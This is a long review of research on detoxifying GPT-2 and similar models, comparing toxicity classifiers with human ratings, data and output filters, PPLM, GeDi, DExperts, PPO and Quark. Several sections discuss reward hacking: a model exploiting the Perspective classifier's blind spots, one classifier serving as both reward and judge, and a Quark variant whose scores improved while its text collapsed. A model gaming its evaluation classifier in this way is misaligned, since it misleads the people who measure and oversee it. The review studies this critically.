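Perplexity does not measure the quality of the text that a detoxified model generates, so Xu and colleagues also ran a human study. They gave the models the first half of each of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect, and had them add 30 tokens. For each example, three crowd workers compared a continuation by ordinary GPT-2 with one by a detoxified model and chose which was less toxic, more fluent, more on topic and closer to the prompt in style.

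All four methods reduced toxicity, although picking the best of ten samples helped little because GPT-2 rarely continued a toxic prompt harmlessly. The methods usually lowered the quality of the text. More than 80 percent of the workers found GeDi's text less topical than GPT-2's, and every method except further training on non-toxic comments made the text less fluent.

The detoxified models did even worse on all three measures of quality when the prompts were in African-American English. Topicality dropped the most, as every method tended to change the subject. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for topicality only half as often on these prompts as on White-aligned ones. GPT-2's trouble with the dialect can't easily explain this, because workers were comparing GeDi's continuations with GPT-2's continuations of the same prompts.

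Each comparison may rest on few prompts, because the researchers paired GPT-2 with a randomly selected method each time. If every prompt had only one such pairing, each method was tested on about a dozen prompts per dialect, and two or three prompts could shift a percentage by 20 points. The results for all four methods moved in the same direction, which is more convincing than any single figure.

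One example from the paper shows how bad the text could get. The speaker in the prompt walks up to a man who is disrespecting a woman and tells him, "I might be a Virgin". GeDi continued the dialect version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". This is nonsense, but it contains no offensive word, and a low toxicity score would not reveal the problem. GeDi's continuation of the translated version, "so I said that she shouldn't wear", is grammatical as far as it goes.

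Steering did not cause every odd continuation. Both PPLM and the best-of-ten method continued the dialect prompt with "in heaven", possibly because "Virgin" was capitalized in that prompt but not in its translation. The best-of-ten method only selects among GPT-2's own samples, so GPT-2 could evidently change the subject this way without steering.

### Biased labels or unfamiliar text?

Xu and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to the correlation of toxic labels with identity terms and African-American English. Because of this correlation, steering a model away from toxicity also steers it away from those terms and that dialect. They concede that some of the loss also comes from training on comments and testing on tweets.

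A shift from comments to tweets would by itself hurt results on all the test texts, since all of them came from Twitter, but some were closer to ordinary comments than others. Paid workers had put the White-aligned tweets into standard grammar, and Groenwold and colleagues had removed hashtags and emoji from the originals. For the tweets with identity terms, the paper mentions no cleaning apart from the toxicity filter. PPLM's 4.3 and 2.1 therefore compare tweets with identity terms to tidied translations, and some of the difference may be unrelated to identity. A better-controlled test would use the same tweets twice, once with "gay" and once with a neutral word in its place.

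Unfamiliarity is an especially serious rival explanation for the results of the model trained further on non-toxic comments. If those comments were mostly in standard English, training on them could have weakened GPT-2's grasp of the dialect even if toxicity labels had played no part in choosing them. Training a second model on a random sample of comments would have settled this, but the paper reports no such run.

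The best argument for biased labels is how GeDi works. Its guide learned from toxic and non-toxic comments in the same collection. If African-American English were equally rare in both, its probabilities under the two labels would fall together and g would stay near one half. Krause and colleagues designed the comparison to cancel out such shared features. GeDi can push consistently against the dialect only if the guide treats it as more typical of toxic comments, which is the correlation Xu and colleagues describe.

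However, the cancellation is unlikely to be perfect. On unfamiliar text, the guide's two estimates can also have random errors, which a high ω magnifies as much as systematic ones. Either kind of error could therefore explain the growing gap in perplexity. The average g for harmless tweets in each dialect would help to tell them apart, but Xu and colleagues don't report it. A systematic bias is still likely because Sap and colleagues had already found one in similar classifiers. Welbl and colleagues also saw uneven losses on Wikipedia sentences about different ethnic groups, which a move to tweets can't explain.

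Safety measures do not necessarily harm speakers of the dialect. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compares Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, with an uncensored version of it on questions in African-American English. Accuracy differed by only 1 percent, but the uncensored model's explanations scored 11 percent higher on a readability formula, which means their language was simpler. The paper treats this as a stronger dialect bias, since the models already tended to give simpler explanations to questions in the dialect. But the comparison covers only questions in African-American English, so the uncensored model may write more simply for everyone.

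### What perplexity on human text can show

A large rise in perplexity on human text means that the model has become less likely to write that text, but it doesn't identify the words responsible, because perplexity averages over tokens. If perplexity on a 20-token tweet rises fourfold, every token may have become four times less likely, which means the model has become worse at the whole sentence. Alternatively, a single token, such as "gay", may have become about a trillion times less likely, which in effect bans the word. Xu and colleagues report only averages over whole sets of tweets, which cannot distinguish these cases.

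A steered model can assign high perplexity to human text and still write good sentences, though within a narrower range. At its default strength, GeDi made the perplexity of tweets nearly infinite, yet Krause and colleagues' judges found its output almost as fluent as GPT-2's. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) describes a method that lowers the probability of tokens that become more likely when a prompt explicitly encourages bad behavior. Bhattacharjee and Ajith report that strong steering with this method raised perplexity on Wikipedia text, while human ratings of fluency and coherence did not fall.

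Low perplexity can be just as misleading. Welbl and colleagues prove that a filter that accepts every text with a probability of at least ε can raise the loss per token on an n-token text by at most −ln(ε)/n. For example, a filter that accepts only one in ten texts that mention Muslims, but all other texts, would cut the model's mentions of Muslims to about a tenth, while raising perplexity on a 30-token text about them by no more than 8 percent. Xu and colleagues left the best-of-ten method out of their perplexity comparison because it doesn't change the model's probabilities, so only the human study could reveal its effects.

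A direct test of whether steered models avoid minority topics would let a model write freely before and after steering and count how often identity terms appear. Xu and colleagues report no such count, and their human study used prompts chosen for dialect, not for identity terms. The evidence for avoidance is therefore weaker than the evidence that steered models handled the dialect badly. Xu and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam, as a real case of avoidance, but they don't show that a toxicity classifier caused it.

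*Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) scored generated text for how favorably it portrayed different groups. DExperts, a steering method that adjusts a model's output probabilities, reduced toxicity the most of the methods compared but made social bias worse than in unsteered GPT-2. Biased portrayal is a different harm from avoidance, because a model can mention a group often and still portray it badly.

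*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses a better-controlled form of perplexity to test for dialect bias. It takes an opening in standard English or African-American English and measures a model's perplexity on a continuation in each dialect. A model without a dialect bias should have lower perplexity on the continuation that matches the opening. Running this test before and after steering would show whether a detoxified model still follows a speaker's dialect or has begun to switch to standard English.

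## DeepMind's comparison of classifier scores with human judges, 2021

Xu and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two texts was less toxic, but both texts in a pair could be toxic, or both harmless. Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, had people rate each text by itself and then compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. By both measures, detoxification had made the models less toxic. But after strong detoxification, the raters disagreed with most of the high toxicity scores that remained.

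### Three ways to lower the score

The team trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web pages. The makers of C4 had already removed pages containing words from a list of profanities, insults and slurs. Only 0.6 percent of its documents score 0.5 or more on Perspective, compared with 4.3 percent of the documents GPT-2 learned from. The team then tried three methods of detoxification, alone and in combination:

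- **Data filter:** The team discards every C4 document that Perspective scores above a threshold and trains a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 leave 85, 57 and 22 percent of the documents.
- **Output filter:** The program returns the first of up to four continuations that a classifier scores below 0.01, or else the best of the four.
- **PPLM:** A small classifier steers the model while it writes, as in the earlier work with GPT-2.

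These data filters are stricter than content moderation, for which the researchers consider thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 advisable. At a threshold of 0.05, the filter discarded 78 percent of C4, and fewer than 1 percent of the discarded documents scored 0.5 or more. Jigsaw's corrections for bias also focus on higher scores, so they may not keep harmless documents about minorities from being discarded at such a low threshold.

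The output filter chooses among four continuations using the team's own Civil Comments classifier, which is based on Google's language model BERT. The team could have used Perspective instead, but they also used it to evaluate the results. The continuation with the lowest Perspective score may be the least toxic, or Perspective may have missed its toxicity, and an evaluation with Perspective would count both cases as successes. With the BERT classifier as the filter, a toxic continuation is selected and scored well only if both classifiers miss its toxicity.

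The separation was only partial, because both classifiers derive from ratings that Jigsaw collected. The team did use Perspective to filter the training data, because it most closely matched the automatic evaluation. Hartmann and colleagues find this overlap throughout the field and object to it because, when the same tool filters the training data and grades the resulting model, its errors go unnoticed in both steps.

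### Scores close to zero

Perspective gave the detoxified models very favorable scores. The table gives the toxicity probability, the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Data filter at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Data filter at 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
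| Data filter at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Output filter and data filter at 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All three, with the data filter at 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

If all toxic prompts were equally likely to produce a continuation scored as toxic, the fall from 0.87 to 0.08 would mean that such continuations dropped from one in 13 to one in 300. The output filter alone did better than the strictest data filter and required no retraining of the language model.

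Welbl and colleagues also calculate that their best results were 6 times lower than the previous record on toxic prompts and 17 times lower on non-toxic ones. These ratios are less reliable than the drop from 0.87 to 0.08, because the team measured both figures for that drop itself but copied the older scores, for GPT-2 with PPLM, from Gehman and colleagues. Jigsaw retrains Perspective from time to time, and *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) warns that comparisons with scores copied from earlier papers may be wrong.

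### What the raters saw

For the human study, the team prepared 300 continuations per setting and gave each to at least three of 49 paid raters. The continuations were up to 100 tokens long and ended at a sentence boundary, which gave raters more text to judge than the usual 20 tokens. Raters judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt. Under the instructions, for example, continuing "Poor people don't deserve to live" with "in nice houses" is toxic, while continuing it with "in squalor" is non-toxic.

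A random sample from a detoxified model would have contained hardly any texts with high scores, so the team oversampled them. It drew 15 percent of the sample from texts that scored 0.75 or more together with their prompts, and another 15 percent from those that scored between 0.5 and 0.75. It then weighted the ratings to correct for the oversampling when it estimated each model's overall toxicity.

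The raters used Perspective's own definition of toxicity. Their average toxicity ratings fell as detoxification got stronger, broadly in line with Perspective's average scores, so the improvement was real, at least in their judgment. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The instructions didn't make clear how to rate sarcasm, neutral reports of violence, or rudeness toward Nazis.

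A smaller study used tweets as prompts, with 100 continuations for each model and dialect. The strictest data filter cut the average human toxicity rating from 0.11 to 0.02 after tweets in African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 after White-aligned tweets. Perspective had given the continuations of African-American English tweets a higher toxicity probability both before filtering (0.72 against 0.59) and after it (0.22 against 0.14). The raters saw no clear difference between the dialects, but with standard errors of up to 0.04, they could have missed a small one.

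As detoxification got stronger, human raters' average toxicity score for continuations that the Perspective classifier scored above 0.75 fell nearly to zero, while Perspective's own average stayed around 0.85. Most of these high scores were false positives. A description of a "refreshing brew with a hint of spiciness" scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons scored 0.95. A review of a music program called "Idiot B+" scored 0.81, probably because of the word "Idiot".

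The figure for the strongest setting, which used all three methods, rests on only three samples. The team found no more for the top band, even after generating a huge number of texts. The steady decline across the weaker settings is better evidence than this figure.

### Why most of the remaining alarms were false

The share of alarms that are false can rise this way even if the classifier is as accurate as before. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, 80 of them toxic, and a classifier flags 80 percent of toxic texts and 2 percent of harmless ones. It flags 64 toxic texts and about 18 harmless ones, so most of its alarms are correct. If detoxification reduces the number of toxic texts to 5, the same classifier flags 4 of them and about 20 harmless texts, so about five out of six alarms are false.

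A developer who keeps lowering the classifier score from there will mostly remove harmless text. Welbl and colleagues doubt that further improvements in the score would make models less toxic to human readers, and suspect they might only add to the side effects. In its summary of the work, DeepMind says automatic measures of toxicity may have reached an "exhaustion point".

Some of the harmless text at risk is about minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7 percent of all the undetoxified model's continuations and in 4.1 percent of those that scored above 0.5. For the model trained with the strictest data filter, 30.2 percent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word. The share of these high-scoring continuations containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9 percent for the undetoxified model to 11.7 percent for the filtered one.

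In a rough check of 50 random continuations, one author judged 32 percent to be false alarms, 34 percent toxic and 34 percent unclear, so the 30.2 percent is not a count of false alarms. The false alarms in the check included a garbled but affectionate anniversary greeting to "all you gay (family)", which scored 0.89.

Newer tools have similar trouble. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Two annotators read 500 sentences from the web and would have kept 88.5 percent of those flagged by the filters and 91.3 percent of those flagged by the guardrails. The sample overrepresented sentences on which the tools disagreed, which may have inflated both figures. In a much larger set without human ratings, four of the seven tools flagged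 mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people.

### False alarms and missed toxicity

A false alarm in a model's output is evidence of a bad measure, but it is not reward hacking, because the model gets a worse score than it deserves. A model exploits a classifier by getting a better score than it deserves, for example by writing insults that the classifier misses (false negatives). A model that had learned to game Perspective would be unlikely to keep producing beer reviews that score 0.90 for toxicity.

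False alarms during training can also lead to reward hacking in another way. If the classifier penalizes harmless texts containing the word "gay", a model can lower its toxicity scores by avoiding the subject. Such texts would then be scarce in its output. Welbl and colleagues report no overall count for the filtered model, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Among texts with high toxicity scores, the share containing "gay" rose about sevenfold. If all prompts of a kind were alike, high-scoring texts as a whole became 3 to 4 times rarer in the test with 20-token continuations, and 7 to 11 times rarer with longer ones. High-scoring texts containing "gay" were therefore probably about as common as before, within a factor of about two, so the filtered model had evidently not stopped using the word.

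The human ratings also test whether the detoxified models had merely learned to be toxic in ways that Perspective overlooks. Most of these models' texts have low Perspective scores, so the low scorers dominated the average human rating once the team had corrected for the oversampling. If the models had exploited Perspective's blind spots, this average would have stayed high, but it fell. The test isn't very sensitive, because only about 105 of the 300 texts per setting came from the lowest quarter of the scale. It would have missed a rise in veiled insults from one text in a hundred to two. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective regularly misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge, so a filter built on it would tend to leave such text in the training data.

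Most of the methods also did little to search for text that the classifiers misjudged. A model trained on filtered data imitates documents that people wrote, and the output filter chooses among at most four ordinary samples. PPLM is the exception because it follows a classifier's gradient at every token. It sometimes produced degenerate text, but the team removed overly repetitive samples before the raters saw them. The human ratings therefore can't show how often PPLM reached a low toxicity score by writing nonsense.

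### Fluent text from a weaker model

Raters found the detoxified models' texts almost as good as the original's. They judged 98 percent of the original model's output comprehensible and 98 percent grammatical, and no method lowered either figure by more than a point. Consistency with the prompt's topic and style varied a little more, from 89 to 96 percent, compared with 92 percent for the original. PPLM scored highest, possibly in part because its worst samples had been removed.

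This looks better than the results of Xu and colleagues, but their side-by-side comparisons can reveal small differences, while ratings that start at 98 percent leave little room to distinguish good text from mediocre text. DeepMind's examples include some evasive continuations. When a prompt predicted what "the 99%" would be, the original model continued with "out. They'll be the losers." The model with the strictest data filter wrote that they would be "able to get the Apple Watch as well". The Perspective score was 0.71 for the first continuation and 0.08 for the second.

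Automatic tests showed a clearer decline in ability. In LAMBADA, a model has to guess the last word of a passage, which requires keeping track of the whole passage. The table also gives the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) on C4 documents with Perspective scores below 0.1 and on those with scores of 0.5 or above.

| Model | LAMBADA accuracy | Loss, score below 0.1 | Loss, score 0.5 or more |
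|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50.1% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Data filter at 0.2 | 48.5% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Data filter at 0.1 | 43.9% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Data filter at 0.05 | 34.9% | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| No filter, 417 million parameters | 41.9% | 2.55 | 2.91 |

The filters are meant to raise the model's loss on toxic documents. On documents with low toxicity scores, the two milder filters did almost no harm, but the strictest one raised perplexity by about 19 percent. On LAMBADA, the model with the strictest filter performed worse than an unfiltered model less than a third its size.

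It is hard to say how much of this comes from removing toxicity. The strictest filter left less than a quarter of the documents, and the paper reports no model trained on an equally small random sample. The researchers saw no signs of overfitting, which makes a simple shortage of data a less likely cause. A change in the mix of documents could also explain the result, because LAMBADA's passages come from novels, and such a strict filter may well discard most text containing conflict, sex or violence.

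Filtering toxic text out of a model's training data also makes the model worse at recognizing toxicity. A toxicity classifier that used the filtered model's internal activations reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.73 instead of 0.78. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) also reports that filtering made models less likely to write toxic text and less able to identify it.

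*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues against filtering. In its experiments, adding more text from the forum 4chan to C4 made the base model more toxic but made it less toxic after steering. DeepMind's results with PPLM favor filtering. On toxic prompts, the steered model had a toxicity probability of 0.37 with the strictest data filter and 0.76 without any. The two studies used different steering methods and different data, so toxic training text may help only when the steering method can use what the model learned from it.

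### Larger losses for some groups

To see which groups filtering affected most, Welbl and colleagues measured the filtered models' loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of four ethnic groups. Filtering raised the loss for every group, and stricter filters raised it more. Before filtering, sentences about female and male actors were almost equally hard to predict, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but after filtering, sentences about women were harder to predict than those about men.

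Sentences about Hispanic Americans were the easiest of the four ethnic groups for the original model, at 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but they had the largest increase. The increase was next largest for Asian Americans, then African Americans, and smallest for European Americans. The original model was no worse on the groups with the largest increases, so an existing weakness can't explain the pattern.

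An existing weakness in African-American English might explain why filtering the training data widened the model's performance gap between dialects. The original model's loss was already 5.53 on tweets in African-American English, compared with 4.77 on White-aligned tweets, and only 0.07 percent of C4's documents are in that dialect. Perspective scores 27.9 percent of the tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4 percent of the White-aligned ones, so a filter based on it probably removed much of the little text in the dialect that C4 had.

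The effect depends on the threshold and on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web text that mentioned people by name. Perspective removed only 0.11 percent of the mentions of Western men and 0.13 percent of those of Western women, while a list of sexual words removed 2.3 percent and 4.2 percent, respectively. Filtering with Perspective therefore need not be as uneven as it was for DeepMind's models, where it removed between 15 and 78 percent of the training documents.

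### How a small average loss can hide a missing topic

Welbl and colleagues' bound on the loss that an output filter can add, −ln(ε)/n per token, has a short proof. The model writes a text x with probability p(x), and the filter accepts it with probability c(x). If the filter rejects the text, the model tries again. The probability that x is the final output is

p(x) · c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance rate. Z is at most 1, so dividing by it can't make the result smaller. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the new probability is at least ε · p(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives the bound.

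With ε = 0.25 and n = 20, the upper bound on the increase in loss is 1.39/20, or about 0.07. A filter that rejects three out of four texts about women, and nothing else, would therefore raise the loss on a 20-token text about women by at most 0.07.

The loss stays small because the filter accepts or rejects each text as a whole, while the measure averages the effect over every token, so even a near-total ban on a topic adds little on long texts. If the filter lets through only one in 100 million texts on a topic, the model will in practice never write about it, but the loss on a 100-token text about the topic rises by at most 0.18. That is about as much as the strictest data filter added on documents with low scores. If one test document in a hundred is about the topic, the average loss over all documents rises by less than 0.002.

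The argument has a precedent in research on image models. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a model that produces noise 99 percent of the time and otherwise draws from an excellent model. Its log-probability for a real image is lower than the excellent model's by at most ln(100), or about 4.6, while good models of small images can differ by thousands. Log-probability, the usual measure, is therefore barely lower even though almost all of the model's output is worthless.

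DeepMind's own output filter drew at most four samples, so the bound does not apply to it, but the paper also gives a formula for always picking the best of K samples. With K = 4, a harmless text that the classifier scores as more toxic than 90% of the model's other texts becomes 250 times rarer. On a text of 100 tokens, that adds only 0.055 to the loss per token.

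## GPT-2 trained on Perspective API scores: PPO and Quark, 2022

DeepMind's filters chose among texts that people or an ordinary language model had already written. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) optimized harder, repeatedly training GPT-2 on its own output with Perspective's score as the reward. The paper tested PPO and a new algorithm, Quark (Quantized Reward Konditioning). Both brought the toxicity probability below 0.05. Human judges saw no loss of quality in Quark's text compared with GPT-2's, although one experimental variant of Quark did degenerate.

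### Sample, score, sort, train

Quark starts with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. It then works in a loop:

1. GPT-2 continues each prompt, and Perspective scores the continuation. The reward runs from 0 (toxic) to 1 (non-toxic). The program stores the prompt, the continuation and the reward in a data pool.
2. The program sorts the pool by reward and cuts it into five groups of equal size. Each group has its own marker, a new token in the model's vocabulary.
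3. The model trains on texts from all five groups by ordinary next-token prediction, with the group's marker in front of each prompt. It thus learns what the continuations in each group look like. A KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the original GPT-2.
4. The updated model continues the prompts again, now with the marker for the best group in front. The program scores these continuations, adds them to the pool and returns to step 2.

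The toxicity run had 16 rounds of sampling over 8,000 training updates. After training, the model always generates text with the best group's marker in front.

Gehman and colleagues had also put a marker in front of each text to label it toxic or non-toxic, but they used a fixed set of documents and barely improved GPT-2. Quark's repeated sampling makes a large difference. Toxicity probability on Lu and colleagues' validation prompts was 0.183 when the original GPT-2 supplied all the samples and 0.035 when the updated model supplied them.

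PPO, the comparison method, needs a second network that predicts the reward of unfinished texts, but Quark does not. Quark also uses only the order of the rewards and ignores their size.

### The main results

The test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts with 25 continuations each. Word-pair diversity is n-gram diversity for two-word runs.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | Word-pair diversity |
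|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 |

DAPT is further training on the 2 percent of web documents that Perspective scored as least toxic. DExperts (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), like GeDi, reweights tokens during generation. It uses one model trained on harmless comments and another trained on toxic ones. At each step, it first discards the tokens that GPT-2 gives low probability, so that the reweighting can't introduce strange words. It then multiplies each remaining token's probability by the square of the ratio of its probability under the harmless model to its probability under the toxic one.

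The improvement carried over to short-story prompts, which were not used to train PPO or Quark. On these prompts, toxicity probability was 0.610 for GPT-2, 0.048 for PPO and 0.018 for Quark. Lu and colleagues did not repeat their runs often enough to give error bars, so the small gap between PPO and Quark on the main test may be due to random variation between training runs.

### Two perplexity scales in one column

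PPO and Quark appear far more fluent than the steered models, but their perplexity scores may not be comparable. Lu and colleagues copied the earlier methods' results from the DExperts paper, which gives GPT-2's perplexity as 25.45, while their own paper gives 11.31. The two papers report identical toxicity and diversity figures for GPT-2, and both teams measured perplexity with the same larger model, GPT-2 XL. The experiments on positive and negative sentiment show a similar discrepancy, with GPT-2's perplexity at 29.28 in the DExperts paper and 11.42 in Lu and colleagues' paper.

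The column therefore seems to mix two scales, a new one for GPT-2, PPO and Quark and an old one for the rest. A fairer comparison divides each figure by GPT-2's perplexity on the same scale. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) provide a check in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, which lists GeDi, DExperts and their own PPO model beside a GPT-2 baseline of 9.58.

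| Method | Rise in perplexity over GPT-2, matching scales | Rise according to Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quark | 10% | – |
| DAPT | 23% | – |
| PPO | 26% | 23% |
| DExperts | 27% | 138% |
| PPLM | 28% | – |
| GeDi | 136% | 159% |

In the first column, DExperts reduced fluency no more than PPO did, although its toxicity probability was three times as high. The two columns have similar figures for PPO and GeDi but very different ones for DExperts. Wu and colleagues allowed up to 48 tokens instead of 20, which may have given the steering more opportunity to degrade the text. In human ratings by Liu and colleagues, DExperts was as fluent as GPT-2, which fits the lower figure better.

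It can also be unclear from an average perplexity what went wrong. In the sentiment experiments, PPLM's average reached 182, which Liu and colleagues traced to occasional texts with extremely high perplexity. Most of its output presumably had a much lower perplexity than the average. GeDi's default settings penalize repeated words, which favors less predictable ones, so detoxification may not explain all of its perplexity of 60.03.

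### One classifier as reward and judge

Perspective's scores were used both as the reward for training PPO and Quark and to measure the toxicity of their output, so they are not an independent check on either method. The comparison also favors PPO and Quark over GeDi and DExperts, which were trained on human-rated comments and did not optimize Perspective's score. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit Perspective's biases, and they cite their human evaluation as confirmation that the output was less toxic.

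The copied scores were also at least half a year older than those of Lu and colleagues, who queried Perspective between January and May 2022. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of one detoxification method only months after its publication, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236, although the text had not changed. A shift of that size would lower DExperts' score from 0.314 to about 0.22, level with PPO, but it could not explain the drop from GPT-2's 0.527 to Quark's 0.196. The comparison between PPO and Quark is safer because the same team scored both.

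Deng and Raffel avoided both problems in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023). They steered GPT-2 with their own reward model, trained on two million of Jigsaw's rated comments, and used Perspective only for evaluation. They also rescored all the earlier methods. Their method had the lowest expected maximum toxicity and roughly matched PPO and Quark once fluency was taken into account. Such low scores are therefore possible without training on Perspective's scores. However, Perspective is only a partly independent measure here, because it and the reward model both rely on Jigsaw's ratings.

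Wu and colleagues (2023) and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) also used Perspective both to supply the reward and to evaluate the results. Other papers added classifiers to the evaluation. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) reports the same relative results from Perspective and from an openly available classifier. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) uses four classifiers, including the one that supplied the reward, to compare ordinary PPO with variants that select their training data. All four rated the best variants roughly ten times less toxic than ordinary PPO. The variants therefore probably didn't score better just by exploiting quirks of the reward classifier, though all four classifiers could miss the same insults.

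### Training only on the best fifth

To find out which parts of Quark mattered, Lu and colleagues changed them one at a time and tested the results on validation prompts.

| Version of Quark | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | Word-pair diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.035 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
| No KL penalty | 0.031 | 13.29 | 0.79 |
| Training on the best group only | 0.014 | 21.92 | 0.43 |
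| Best group only, without markers | 0.146 | 14.19 | 0.73 |

Training on the best group alone produced the lowest toxicity of any version and by far the worst text. Perplexity rose by 72 percent, and more than half of the word pairs were repeats.

Those repeats may have occurred across continuations rather than within a single one. Quark's evaluation follows that of Liu and colleagues, who define diversity over all 25 continuations of a prompt, so it also falls when the continuations resemble one another. The high perplexity also suggests this explanation, since repetition within a text usually lowers perplexity. Perhaps the model attached the same few inoffensive phrases to a prompt whether or not they fitted, but this is a guess, because the paper prints no samples from this run.

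Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the texts in the best group. This result is the closest to reward hacking in their paper, because stricter selection improved the score while two other measures got much worse. But no human judged this version, and nobody has identified an error in Perspective that would explain the result. It may therefore be distribution collapse, which can happen without a flaw in the classifier.

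The version without markers makes the result harder to interpret. If all the training texts come from the best group, they all carry the same marker, so removing it should have little effect. But without it, toxicity probability was ten times higher and most of the diversity returned. The paper does not explain this, and without repeated runs it's hard to know how reliably the collapse would recur.

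### Why the KL penalty mattered so little

Removing the KL penalty from Quark raised perplexity by less than 5 percent and left diversity unchanged. This is surprising because people who later trained models using PPO without the penalty reported that the models produced gibberish.

One reason is probably that Quark trains on all five groups. Four fifths of its training texts come from outside the best group, and the model has to keep predicting them with the same weights, which ties it to GPT-2's ordinary range of language. The pool also keeps the samples from the first rounds. Quark uses only the order of the rewards, so a small advantage in score can't become a very large advantage in probability, as it can in the formula for the ideal model under a KL penalty. In any single round, a text's share of the best group can be at most five times its share of the whole pool.

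Quark's penalty also only weakly discourages strange text. PPO's penalty averages log(p/p0) over what the trained model writes, where p is the trained model's probability and p0 is the original model's. Quark's averages log(p0/p) over the words the original model would choose. Suppose training raises an odd word's probability from one in a million to one in ten and shrinks the others in proportion. PPO's penalty for this change is about 1.06, but Quark's is only 0.11. The original model would almost never choose the odd word, so the increase barely affects Quark's average. Quark's penalty mainly discourages the model from making ordinary words less likely.

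The run on the best group alone supports this account. It collapsed even though it presumably kept the penalty, since the standard version it is compared with has one. For Quark, the mix of training texts seems to have mattered more than the penalty. A larger β still lowered perplexity and slightly raised toxicity, as expected.

### What people saw in single texts

The human evaluation compared Quark with each of the six other models on 100 prompts, using two continuations per prompt from each model, for a total of 200 comparisons per other model. Three raters per pair chose the less rude or disrespectful text. The last column converts each other model's toxicity probability into toxic texts per thousand, assuming that all prompts are equally likely to lead to toxic text. Quark's figure is 1.4 per thousand.

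| Rival | Quark less toxic | Quark more toxic | Rival's toxicity probability | Rival's toxic texts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 21% | 7% | 0.520 | 29 |
| PPLM | 20% | 8% | 0.518 | 29 |
| DAPT | 12% | 12% | 0.360 | 18 |
| GeDi | 15% | 6% | 0.217 | 10 |
| DExperts | 14% | 10% | 0.128 | 5 |
| PPO | 12% | 12% | 0.044 | 2 |

Toxicity probability, as scored by Perspective, fell from 0.520 with GPT-2 to 0.035 with Quark, while people preferred Quark in only 21 percent of comparisons and GPT-2 in 7 percent. This gap doesn't by itself show overoptimization, because toxicity probability measures how often at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, and the raters saw only one continuation from each model.

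A rater who agreed with Perspective about every text and cared only whether the score reached 0.5 would prefer Quark in about 3 percent of comparisons and call nearly all the others a tie, because GPT-2 writes about 29 toxic texts per thousand and Quark 1.4. The share would be higher if toxic continuations cluster on certain prompts, since 29 per thousand is the lowest average rate that can produce GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.520. Either way, one should expect a modest preference for Quark even if Perspective is always right. The actual raters preferred one text or the other in 28 percent of cases, perhaps because they could also choose the milder of two harmless texts.

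DExperts shows the same pattern without any training on Perspective's scores. Its toxicity probability was a quarter of GPT-2's, but people in Liu and colleagues' evaluation rated it less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than they rated it more toxic. A large gain on the worst of 25 continuations and a small gain in pairwise human comparisons is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model has exploited the classifier that scores it.

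The tie with PPO is even less informative, because by Perspective's scores the two models differ by less than one toxic text per thousand, too small a difference to detect in 200 comparisons.

Raters saw no difference between DAPT and Quark, even though DAPT's toxicity probability is ten times Quark's and they clearly preferred Quark to GPT-2. Quark's score may exaggerate its lead over DAPT. The tie could also be due to chance, since the margin of error with 200 comparisons is about 7 percentage points either way. On the story prompts, raters found Quark less toxic than DAPT in 16 percent of comparisons and more toxic in 10 percent, which makes chance a somewhat more likely explanation.

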